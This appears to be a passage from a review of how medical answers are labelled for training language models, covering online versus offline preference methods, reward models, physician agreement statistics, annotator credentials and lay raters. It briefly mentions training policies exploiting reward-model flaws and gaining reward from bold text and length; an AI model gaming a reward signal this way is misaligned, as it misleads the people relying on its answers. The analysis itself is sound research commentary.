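The team attributes DPO's last place to its stored pairs, which gave the model no chance to explore and correct its own reasoning. The order of the results fits this explanation, but PPO and GRPO both use new answers generated during training, and the gap between them is as large as the gap between DPO and PPO. The design of the reward mattered at least as much as using new answers. When the team merged safety and quality into one weighted sum, GRPO's accuracy fell to 73.15, below PPO's.

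The DPO and GRPO runs also differed in the source of their answers and in their questions, not only in how fresh the answers were. Three much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answer pairs for DPO, so the labels never covered the small model's own mistakes. The GRPO run used a separate set of questions. To isolate the effect of labels going out of date, the team would have had to label the small model's own first answers, train one copy on them, and train another on fresh answers to the same questions.

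The results are also statistically uncertain because the paper gives only one per method, with no margins of error. If overall accuracy is a share of the 795 questions, chance could move each figure by about three points in either direction. GRPO's component scores for proficiency, excellence and safety (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) are also identical to those reported elsewhere for the reward model, which had a different task. One set may have been copied into the wrong table.

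The comparison is therefore modest evidence that fresh answers help. It did not test the value of having doctors score them, because automatic graders supplied the training signal for all three methods.

### The reward model as a stand-in

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same obstacle in using human feedback to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to reward all of it would have been too expensive. The researchers had to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

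"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" addressed this problem by having people judge a small sample and training a model to predict their judgements for everything else. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one in three to five seconds. Their choices covered less than 1% of the program's experience. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most standard tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

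The program kept practising while contractors judged its clips and the reward model trained, so it never had to wait for a person. The clips came from its latest behaviour, so the labels stayed up to date. Christiano and colleagues found that this steady supply of new labels improved performance and stopped the program from exploiting flaws in the reward model. They also tried to pick the most informative clips for contractors to judge, by training several reward models and choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse.

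Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described the same division of labour for InstructGPT. OpenAI's team made the reward model by removing a language model's final layer, which turns the network's internal calculations into probabilities for the next word, and training the rest to produce a single number.

Human judgements cost much more in medicine. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons in one set of robot experiments. At four seconds each, these take about 47 minutes. If a doctor needed five minutes for each, they would take 58 hours. A medical reward model therefore has to learn from fewer judgements for the same money, even though the differences it has to detect are subtler than whether a robot has landed on its feet.

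### Where doctors can still score answers directly

Direct scoring is practical when there are few answers and training does not have to pause for the scores. Offline training on a few thousand examples meets both conditions. Doctors spent 632 hours on ClinAlign's 7,034 examples, about a sixteenth of the time that ConRub-Med's run would need at five minutes an answer, and they could spread the work over weeks. Offline sets also become expensive as they grow. ProMedical's training set has about 52,000 questions. If physicians had compared one pair of answers for each question, at the half hour and $4 that Geng and colleagues allowed for the test set, the work would have taken 26,000 hours and cost $208,000.

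During online training, doctors can score an occasional sample of the answers. Suppose a team with ConRub-Med's set-up paused every 100 steps and asked twenty doctors to score 500 of the newest answers. At five minutes per answer, each pause would last just over two hours. Four pauses would produce 2,000 scores, covering 1.6% of all the answers, for $4,000 at $24 an hour or $33,000 at $200. The team could use the scores to retrain a reward model or to check whether the automatic grader had started to reward a new fault. It could also keep training while the doctors worked, as Christiano and colleagues did, though the scores would then be slightly out of date.

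Another option is to send doctors only the answers that the grader scores equally. ConRub-Med's tied groups contained 3,388 pairs of answers over the whole run. Doctors could have judged them all in 282 hours, for about $6,800 at the lower wage. Zhu and colleagues used a language model instead, and it found a consistent winner in only 120 pairs. Many of the rest may have been equally good, so doctors might have spent much of their time confirming ties.

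Doctors can judge answers most easily after training, when nothing depends on a quick reply. Liévin and colleagues asked board-certified clinicians to compare their trained model with the original on 97 cases, without telling them which was which, and the clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. That many cases are enough to establish such a clear preference, but they could easily contain no example of a rare, dangerous mistake. If a model made a serious mistake in one in every hundred consultations, there would be a 38% chance that none appeared in the 97 cases.

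## How often do doctors agree about a medical answer?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who checked the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, one model's answer to it and one criterion, which the physicians marked as met or not met. The analysis used the physician gradings that accompany HealthBench, which contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians.

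The other 77.5% is the raw agreement, the share of cases in which the verdicts match. Some of those matches would occur even if the doctors never read the answers. Overall, 77% of the verdicts were "met", so two doctors who marked "met" at random 77% of the time would still often agree:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.593 + 0.053 = 0.646

Kappa measures how far the doctors got beyond that, as a fraction of the distance they could have gone:

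kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The calculation assumes two raters per case, which is true of 94.1% of cases.

These figures imply that out of every 1,000 cases, both doctors say "met" in about 657, both say "not met" in about 118, and they disagree in 225. A second doctor therefore agrees with a "met" verdict 85% of the time, but with a "not met" verdict only 51% of the time. This is a problem for developers who want to use the verdicts to correct a model's faults, because the verdicts that identify faults are the ones a second doctor is least likely to confirm.

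### High agreement with a low kappa

Ahmed and colleagues' Bangladeshi dataset of 2,000 short answers is an extreme case of high agreement that is no better than chance. The two doctors who checked each answer gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time, but 95% of all ratings were approvals, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (kappa = −0.011). Both doctors rejected the same answer in four cases. If each had rejected 5% of answers at random, this would have happened about five times.

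Nearly all the answers were good, so there were few faults on which two raters could have agreed. Kappa could therefore be low even if the doctors were careful. The 90.4% agreement doesn't show that they could recognise a bad answer. In 192 cases, one rater approved an answer that the other rejected.

Ahmed and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.894 on the same ratings. For two options, its baseline is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, compared with 90.5% for kappa. Researchers often recommend AC1 when one verdict is much more common than the other, because it is more stable. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly. It is calculated from an assumption about how raters would behave if they had nothing to agree about, so a researcher who replaces kappa with AC1 is measuring something different.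 In Bangladesh, AC1 mostly reflects the doctors' shared approval of good answers, while kappa shows that they hardly ever rejected the same ones.

One set of answers can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to mark five language models' answers to questions from German medical flashcards. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from one small model and 82.9% of those from a larger one, yet kappa was 0.62 for the small model and 0.66 for the large one. The small model was nearly always wrong, so more agreement on its answers was expected by chance, which kappa corrects for.

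The number of possible answers also affects how much agreement to expect by chance. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered three levels of questions about cancer patients' files. On the third level, with files from a Munich hospital, they agreed only 61.4% of the time, but kappa was 0.57, which implies chance agreement of about 10%, so they did much better than guessing. On the first level, with files from an American database, they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "false". The American figure rests on only 40 questions, so its kappa could easily be off by 0.25 or more.

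### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas examined whether the disputes came from strict and lenient doctors, badly written criteria or something else. In their model, the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving a remainder of 81.8%. The share of verdicts marked "met" has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between physicians and about 17 between criteria.

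The small share for physicians means that most of them pass about the same proportion of answers, though two doctors could each pass 77% and still disagree about which ones. It also means that removing a few outlying doctors would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians, overall disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

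They describe the remainder as noise in judgement, meaning doctors' different reactions to particular cases and each doctor's own inconsistency. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case itself. Some answers meet a criterion and others do not, and this variation adds to the remainder even when both doctors give the same verdicts. The remainder would be large even if doctors agreed perfectly, since knowing the criterion isn't enough to tell whether a particular answer meets it.

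We can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. If paired verdicts, coded as 0 or 1, differ in 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.1125. This is 62% of the total variance of 0.1807, and it includes the physicians' 2.4%.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| How lenient the physician is overall | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it is | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers that both doctors recognise | About 22% |
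| Disagreement over particular cases | About 60% |

So about a quarter of the 81.8% is agreement. The rest is real disagreement, but we can't tell what kind, because when only two raters split, there is no majority to suggest who made the mistake. No physician graded the same case twice, so we also can't tell from the data how often doctors would have changed their own verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors are that inconsistent about chatbot answers, many of the disagreements in the 60% would disappear on a second reading, though new ones might appear in other cases.

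Doctors also disagree more about borderline answers in HealthBench. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for answers that nearly every physician passed and 38.5% for those with a pass rate below one half. The fitted curve rises and then falls, which suggests that doctors also agree on clearly bad answers, though much less reliably than on clearly good ones. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a pass rate near 50% requires split votes. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without each case's own votes, it explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement.

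### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas matched 8,526 cases to tags that physicians had given some HealthBench conversations in a separate exercise. The tags recorded the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Some conversations lacked information that the user could have supplied or were ambiguously worded, while others were complete but concerned a point on which medicine has no settled answer.

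| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among doctors by 2.55. True medical uncertainty left the odds about the same, multiplying them by 1.01 (margin of error 0.82 to 1.25).

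The stomach-ache example shows how this could happen. The patient doesn't say in the first message where the pain is. One doctor imagines an ordinary upset stomach and passes Draft B, with its home remedies, as safe advice, while another imagines appendicitis and fails it. They would probably agree if they knew where it hurt. Doctors don't have to disagree when the medical evidence is uncertain, since they can agree that the evidence for a treatment is mixed and that a good answer should mention it.

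The comparison doesn't prove that adding the missing facts would settle the disputes, because it relies only on tags. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context are also its most disputed group, at 30.0%, compared with 19.2% for criteria on expressing uncertainty. Doctors may disagree about how many questions an answer should include, however much the patient has revealed. The tags also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

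Nothing else in the data predicts disputes well. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than those that call for a factual check, but the wording and length of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained 1.2% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputes from numerical representations of the full text, and did no better than chance. A project therefore can't easily identify contentious cases in advance and send only those to extra doctors.

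### Tasks on which doctors agree more or less

Comparing agreement across studies is risky because their doctors, answers and statistics all differ, so the safest evidence comes from the same doctors doing two tasks. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians rate the difficulty of each flashcard question and the correctness of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty. The physicians could see a reference answer when they judged correctness, but they had to judge difficulty from their own experience.

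*MedTutor* (2026) reports an even larger gap in agreement between two tasks. Two radiologists reached an alpha of 0.66 when rating the quality of textbook summaries and 0.05 when rating multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that rating the questions needed more detailed guidelines.

Agreement seems to be higher on narrow questions. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares rankings of human doctors and two AI systems in ten scenarios, each played separately by two patient actors. Checklists written for each scenario, with items such as history-taking and warning signs, gave fairly consistent rankings. General ratings of how clearly the doctor explained things or addressed the patient's concerns were much less reliable. Because the actors had separate consultations, some of the differences may have come from the conversations themselves.

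Doctors often agree when they are looking for definite mistakes. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into step-by-step medical arguments, for example by inventing a test result or leaving out a safety check. Physicians then marked which steps were wrong. Two independent sets of marks matched on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. The physicians were reviewing labels proposed by the system that built the benchmark, which may have raised their agreement.

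The highest figures come from intensive care. For *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had at least two of five senior physicians label half-hour periods from patients' stays. Reliability was higher for descriptions of the patient (0.985 for whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, and 0.980 for acute problems) than for judgments about what to do (0.916 for actions to avoid and 0.826 for recommended actions). The physicians could see the whole stay, including what happened afterwards, so they had far more information than HealthBench's graders.

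Shen and colleagues report a reliability of 0.826 but don't name the statistic. Physicians rated recorded actions as best practice, acceptable or potentially harmful. If 0.826 is the raw share of matching ratings, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.59, because 72% of the actions were best practice and many ratings would therefore match by chance. The team also dropped labels on which physicians did not agree, including 13% of those for actions to avoid, so the published labels show more agreement than there was among the physicians. It is unclear whether the team calculated reliability before or after dropping them.

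Agreement is much lower when doctors have to weigh one value against another. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Eight physicians labelled whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59.0% of these labels. In most disagreements, one physician considered a value irrelevant and the other did not. Rarely did one physician think an option promoted a value while the other thought it violated that value.

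A separate panel of 25 physicians chose between the options, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.24. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The team had selected cases that required a trade-off, so the result doesn't show how often doctors would disagree about ordinary questions.

In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) found 55.9% agreement among 12 physicians on multiple-choice ethics questions written by language models. For example, the physicians disagreed about whether to keep a teenager's questions about sexual health confidential and when to consult an ethics committee instead of deciding alone. They rated the questions as only moderately complex.

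### Why the figures don't form a league table

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, report one of the highest agreement scores for free-text answers. Three specialists in a group of rare lymphatic diseases rated the accuracy of 175 answers from 1 to 5. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.85. The specialists judged only one quality, in a field they all knew well. The wide range of answers also made a high ICC easier to reach, since they came from seven models whose average scores ranged from 2.64 to 4.77. If all the answers had been as good as the best model's, the ICC would probably have been much lower, even if the specialists had applied the same standards.

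| What the doctors judged | Raw agreement | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: a patient's state, problems and treatment in intensive care | – | 0.83 to 0.99, type not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues: accuracy of an answer, from 1 to 5 | – | ICC 0.85 |
| Zheng and colleagues: which steps of an argument are wrong | 84.7% | Kappa 0.69 |
| Philipp and colleagues: whether a short answer is correct | 84.1% | Kappa 0.61 |
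| Chandak and colleagues: which values an option promotes | 59.0% | Alpha 0.53 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas: whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | Kappa about 0.36 |
| Chandak and colleagues: which option to recommend | About 62% (estimated) | Kappa 0.24 |
| Ahmed and colleagues: whether a short answer is acceptable | 90.4% | Kappa −0.01 |
| Soffer and colleagues: an ethics question | 55.9% | – |

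Sorting the rows by raw agreement would change their order. Of the two rows from Chandak and colleagues, one has a kappa of 0.24, which implies raw agreement of about 62% if its two options were equally popular. That is slightly above the 59.0% for labelling values, but the labelling has more than twice the chance-corrected score because it offered three choices and its alpha gives partial credit for near misses.

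Soffer and colleagues' 55.9% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options per question. Kappa would be about 0.41, higher than HealthBench's, if the questions had four equally popular options, but 0.12 if they had two. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that scores from different measures aren't always comparable, and that a single score needs a margin of error and some account of how common each label was.

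The broad pattern holds despite these problems, because it also appears within individual studies. Doctors agree most when they have a reference answer or a full record and must decide whether something specific is true. They agree less when they must fill in missing facts, rate a general quality or choose between goals.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

Developers usually want one label per answer, and the simplest way to get it is to treat disagreement as error that more votes will cancel out. *STABLEVAL* (2026) contrasts this with newer methods that keep the full spread of verdicts, on the view that disagreement is informative.

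The best case for keeping the spread of ratings comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health on eight qualities. Although the psychiatrists had detailed written scales and practised together for 90 minutes, their intraclass correlations (ICCs), a measure of agreement, were only between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed as much about answers to people with hallucinations as about answers to people with suicidal thoughts, and less about answers on attention deficit disorder.

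The ICC was lowest for whether the answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 answers to which Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews, Expert C said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because either was careless. Averaging their scores for those 163 answers would give a 3, which fits neither standard. A reward model trained on that average would learn that such answers are mediocre but not how to improve them.

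For this quality, Jafari and colleagues go too far in concluding that no amount of averaging or better measurement can resolve such differences. The psychiatrists disagree about whether an answer needs a reminder, but they could surely agree about whether it contains one. A rubric could make the reminder a separate criterion, and someone would then have to decide openly how much weight to give it. Three people are also too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. The paper describes its harm scale inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it's hard to know whether Expert C saw more danger in the answers than the others did.

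HealthBench gives some support to the opposite view, that legitimate differences in practice are not the main cause of disagreement. If they were, doctors should have disagreed more about conversations on unsettled medical questions, but they didn't. They did disagree more about conversations that lacked information, which a developer can fix by adding the facts. But most of the disagreement has no known cause, so it doesn't support either view.

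Some apparent disagreements arise because doctors are unsure of the answer. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism, and their agreement was slightly below chance (kappa = −0.06). One of them, a gastroenterologist, had rated the simulators as comparable in 22 of 41 scenarios, mostly outside gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher in the other 19, although excluding one rater's undecided cases would tend to raise it anyway. Philipp and colleagues let their physicians abstain, and the typical abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Without that option, some physicians would have guessed, and some of their guesses would have looked like differences of opinion.

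A majority vote can't show whether the outvoted doctor missed something or had a good reason to differ. When two of Philipp and colleagues' physicians failed to settle an answer, another physician's vote produced a majority 91.6% of the time, but with only two verdicts available, a third vote nearly always breaks a tie.

The doctors' reasons for disagreeing are more informative. If one doctor passes Draft D and another fails it for its false reassurance, the first probably missed a sentence and would admit it when shown. A developer who kept that vote as a legitimate perspective would be preserving a mistake. But if two doctors have read the same facts and still disagree about whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, a single label hides a choice that patients might want to know about. Chandak and colleagues gave each of their dilemmas to 12 language models ten times. The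 typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians.

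## Who is qualified to label medical answers?

People who label medical answers range from students to senior hospital specialists, and the qualifications projects require don't always fit the task. For example, *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had general practitioners compare answers about medical images. The table compares this project with four others.

| Project | Annotators | What they judged |
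|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Licensed physicians | Two answers against a rubric, across 26 specialties |
| Zheng and colleagues | 86 physicians from top-ranked Chinese hospitals | Which steps of a medical argument are wrong |
| Lyu and colleagues | 111 attending and chief physicians | Which of two answers is better, and whether a rubric is right |
| Ding and colleagues | Three registered general practitioners with 4–5 years' experience | Which of two answers about an image is better, on six qualities |
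| Hao and colleagues | 36 medical students and other trainees | Which sentences of a case matter to an exam question |

Hao and colleagues had a good reason to use trainees, because exams of this kind are written mainly for medical students. General practitioners are a less obvious choice for Ding and colleagues' images, which cover 13 organ systems and include microscope slides of tissue. As evidence of reliability, Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two answers. They also report that all three agreed for most of the six qualities, which is more informative.

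Zheng and colleagues recruited doctors from "Grade-A tertiary" hospitals, the top rank in China's system. These doctors probably see many complicated cases, but a hospital's rank doesn't indicate a particular doctor's specialty or years of practice.

### Credentials and test scores

Most projects qualify annotators by credential, such as a licence, a job title or a number of years in practice. A project has to check credentials only once, and the check keeps out people with no medical training. But a licence shows only that a doctor once met a general standard, not that they read each answer carefully or judge it fairly.

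Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found signs that physicians judge AI answers unfairly when they know the source. Physicians at two leading American universities rated answers to 150 patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The six physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated the two kinds about equally. The three who did know gave GPT-3 significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Some of the difference may be due to the groups having different members, but a project can easily avoid the problem by hiding the source.

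The alternative is to test annotators on items with known answers and keep those who score well. This can exclude a careless specialist and admit a capable student, but short tests are imprecise. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an annotator who is right 70% of the time still has a 24% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 37% chance of failing.

A longer test helps only if its items resemble the later work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on "case specificity", the finding that a doctor's performance on one case doesn't predict performance on the next. They also cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors was at the level of individual questions. A doctor who does well on twenty heart cases may therefore do badly on skin cases, or even on the next heart case.

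Hao and colleagues avoided this problem, because the exam question itself served as the test for every item, and 47% of submissions passed. But the questions were multiple choice, with four options in most cases and ten in the rest, so a blind guess would succeed about 19% of the time. If k is the share of submissions in which the trainee knew the answer, and everybody else guessed, then:

k + 0.19 × (1 − k) = 0.47, so k = 0.34

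The other 13% were lucky guesses, and they make up more than a quarter of the marks that the team accepted.

This kind of screening also removes hard questions, because a question drops out if nobody answers it correctly. The finished dataset contains 77% to 83% of the questions sampled from each of three sources, but only 42% of those from the fourth, MedXpertQA, whose questions have ten options. A few questions dropped out because every sentence in them was relevant, not because they were hard. The dataset therefore lacks trainees' marks for many of the questions on which a specialist's opinion would have added most.

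Any test also needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides which opinions count as mistakes. Zheng and colleagues, who had already selected their physicians by hospital, accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and discarded 1,600 of 14,982 items for lack of that support. This rule removes physicians' mistakes, but also cases where a physician noticed something the models had missed.

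Even so, the physicians' review improved the labels. A reward model trained on reviewed data detected more of the wrong steps than one trained on unreviewed data, by 6.55 percentage points, and its false alarm rate on sound arguments was 2.1% rather than 5.6%. The test items had gone through the same review, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions.

### Three physicians against the original users

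ClinAlign offers the largest direct comparison between doctors and ordinary users. Its 7,034 pairs of answers already had preference labels from either Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, or HelpSteer3, a public dataset. Lyu and colleagues then had three physicians label each pair independently. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the others, with an overall kappa of 0.47. They matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time.

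Lyu and colleagues conclude that physicians agree more with each other than with users. This is correct, but a reader who compares 0.47 with 0.60 would conclude the opposite. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and a match rate does not. For a fair comparison, we need the rate at which two physicians match. When three physicians are unanimous, all three possible pairs of them agree, and when they split two to one, one pair in three agrees:

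0.552 + (0.448 × 1/3) = 0.70

| Who is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 70% | 0.47 |
| A physician and the original user label | 60–64% | 0.29–0.36 (estimated) |

The physicians' two figures imply chance agreement of about 44%, and the estimate for users assumes the same rate. Chance agreement would be at least 50% with only two possible labels, so the annotators could probably also choose a tie.

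Users therefore disagree with a physician on about 6 to 10 more pairs in every hundred than a second physician would. Over the whole dataset, that is 430 to 710 disagreements on top of the about 2,100 between any two physicians.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. Carelessness or lack of knowledge could produce the same numbers even if users and physicians wanted the same answers. Suppose there are no ties, every pair has a right answer, and each person picks it with a fixed probability. Two physicians would agree 70% of the time if each were right 82% of the time, and a user would agree with a physician 60% to 64% of the time if the user were right 66% to 72% of the time.

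The two explanations have different consequences for a reward model trained on the users' labels. If users only make more mistakes, the reward model learns to rank answers in the same order, but with smaller gaps between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer preferred 82% of the time scores 1.5 higher than the alternative, while one preferred 69% of the time scores 0.8 higher. The developer can compensate for this noise by collecting more labels. But if users consistently prefer something else, such as an easy answer over a correct one, the reward model learns to score it higher, and more labels reinforce the error.

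### What lay people notice and what they miss

Shekar and colleagues tested whether lay people notice when medical answers are inaccurate. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a random mix of accurate GPT-3 answers, inaccurate ones and doctors' answers, without naming the source.

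| Answer | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Own understanding of it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |

The inaccurate answers scored at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score inaccurate GPT-3 answers above doctors' answers. Length doesn't explain the result, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. The doctors' answers were often hurried and full of typing errors, which probably made them harder to follow.

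One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help, but with no guarantee. That answer sounds sensibly cautious, and a lay person has no way of knowing that the surgery is the wrong treatment.

"Low accuracy" covered any answer that most of the physicians marked "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and someone who had the condition might know more about it and read more carefully.

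Results for more recent models are similar. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency. The lay people rated all three about equally well. But they were rating usefulness, clarity and trust rather than medical qualities, so their similar ratings may simply mean that the answers were equally clear.

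The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. This makes sense if the extra details are technical. But Afolabi and colleagues compared five medical ratings with three lay ratings for each of three models, and with 45 comparisons, a few correlations are likely to appear by chance.

It is better for doctors and patients to rate answers on the same scales, as they did in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Three specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and three patients with the disease rated two sets of answers to 263 questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a patient handbook written mostly by doctors. Both groups found ChatGPT more complete. The specialists judged the handbook more accurate, while the patients leaned towards ChatGPT. The patients also found the handbook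 more empathetic, but the specialists saw no difference. With three people in each group, these differences could reflect the individual raters rather than their groups. The specialists also co-wrote the study, which came partly from the hospital centre that produced the handbook, so they may have recognised its answers.

Lay people can notice serious weaknesses in some answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared replies that physicians and a chatbot wrote to people with cancer. When a message only asked for information, the panel gave both the physicians and the chatbot low marks for trustworthiness in 22% of ratings. When it involved a medical decision, the panel gave low marks to the chatbot in 49% of ratings and to the physicians in 7%. The panel also found the chatbot's replies to these messages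 much less complete than the physicians'. Lay people may be able to tell when a reply fails to settle a decision, but they could still miss a false statement in a reply that looks complete.

Doctors and lay people disagree less about tone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients, clinicians and outside raters nearly all judged chatbots' replies at least as empathetic as physicians'. The chatbots' average advantage was large, about one standard deviation. But in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, lay participants found replies more empathetic if they believed a physician had written them, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies presented as a physician's.

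Clinicians are also drawn to length and layout. On *MedArena* (2026), a site where clinicians vote between models' answers, the winning answers had a median of 4,386 characters and the losing ones 3,804. Bold text and lists also affected the votes. Length had no clear effect of its own once the analysis controlled for these other features, and correcting for style hardly changed the ranking of the models. But a reward model scores individual answers, so even a modest preference for bold text gives the policy an easy way to earn a higher reward. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a confident tone, because the answers differed in many other ways.

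### One, four and twenty-three years of experience

How much experience a doctor needs depends on the question. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions about medicines that staff, mainly at a German university hospital, had sent to its drug information centre. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared the centre's replies with ChatGPT's.

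| Experience | Preferred the centre's reply | Found an error in ChatGPT's reply | Found an error in the centre's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The three doctors would have produced almost identical preference pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 for their preferences. They agreed much less on whether a reply contained a factual error, with an alpha of 0.486. ChatGPT's mistakes included describing an antibiotic ingredient as a sedative and an insulin as a painkiller. The newest doctor was as useful as the most senior for a project that only needs to know which reply is better, but the choice of doctor mattered a great deal if each error had to be marked.

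The choices were unusually easy because ChatGPT's replies were much worse. The doctors also recognised its replies almost every time, so they may have voted against the chatbot instead of judging the text. When both answers are good, the better one may be the one without a subtle mistake, and choosing it requires the same skill as finding the mistake. Preference labels from junior doctors are therefore likely to become less reliable as models improve.

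Nobody established which of the reported errors were real, so a doctor who listed more of them could have been better at spotting errors or just stricter about what counted as one. Krichevsky and colleagues note that the doctors sometimes counted omissions as errors. The study also had only one doctor at each level.

### Does a matching specialty help?

There is little direct evidence that labels improve when physicians work within their own specialty, such as cardiologists labeling answers about the heart. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others (p = 0.40).

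The test was weak, as Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, because the physicians were anonymous. A language model sorted the conversations into 26 fields, and a physician's presumed specialty was the most common field among their other cases. On average, that field covered only 42% of the physician's cases. Family medicine and internal medicine together account for about 41% of the conversations, so a heart surgeon who graded a general mixture could easily be classified as a family doctor.

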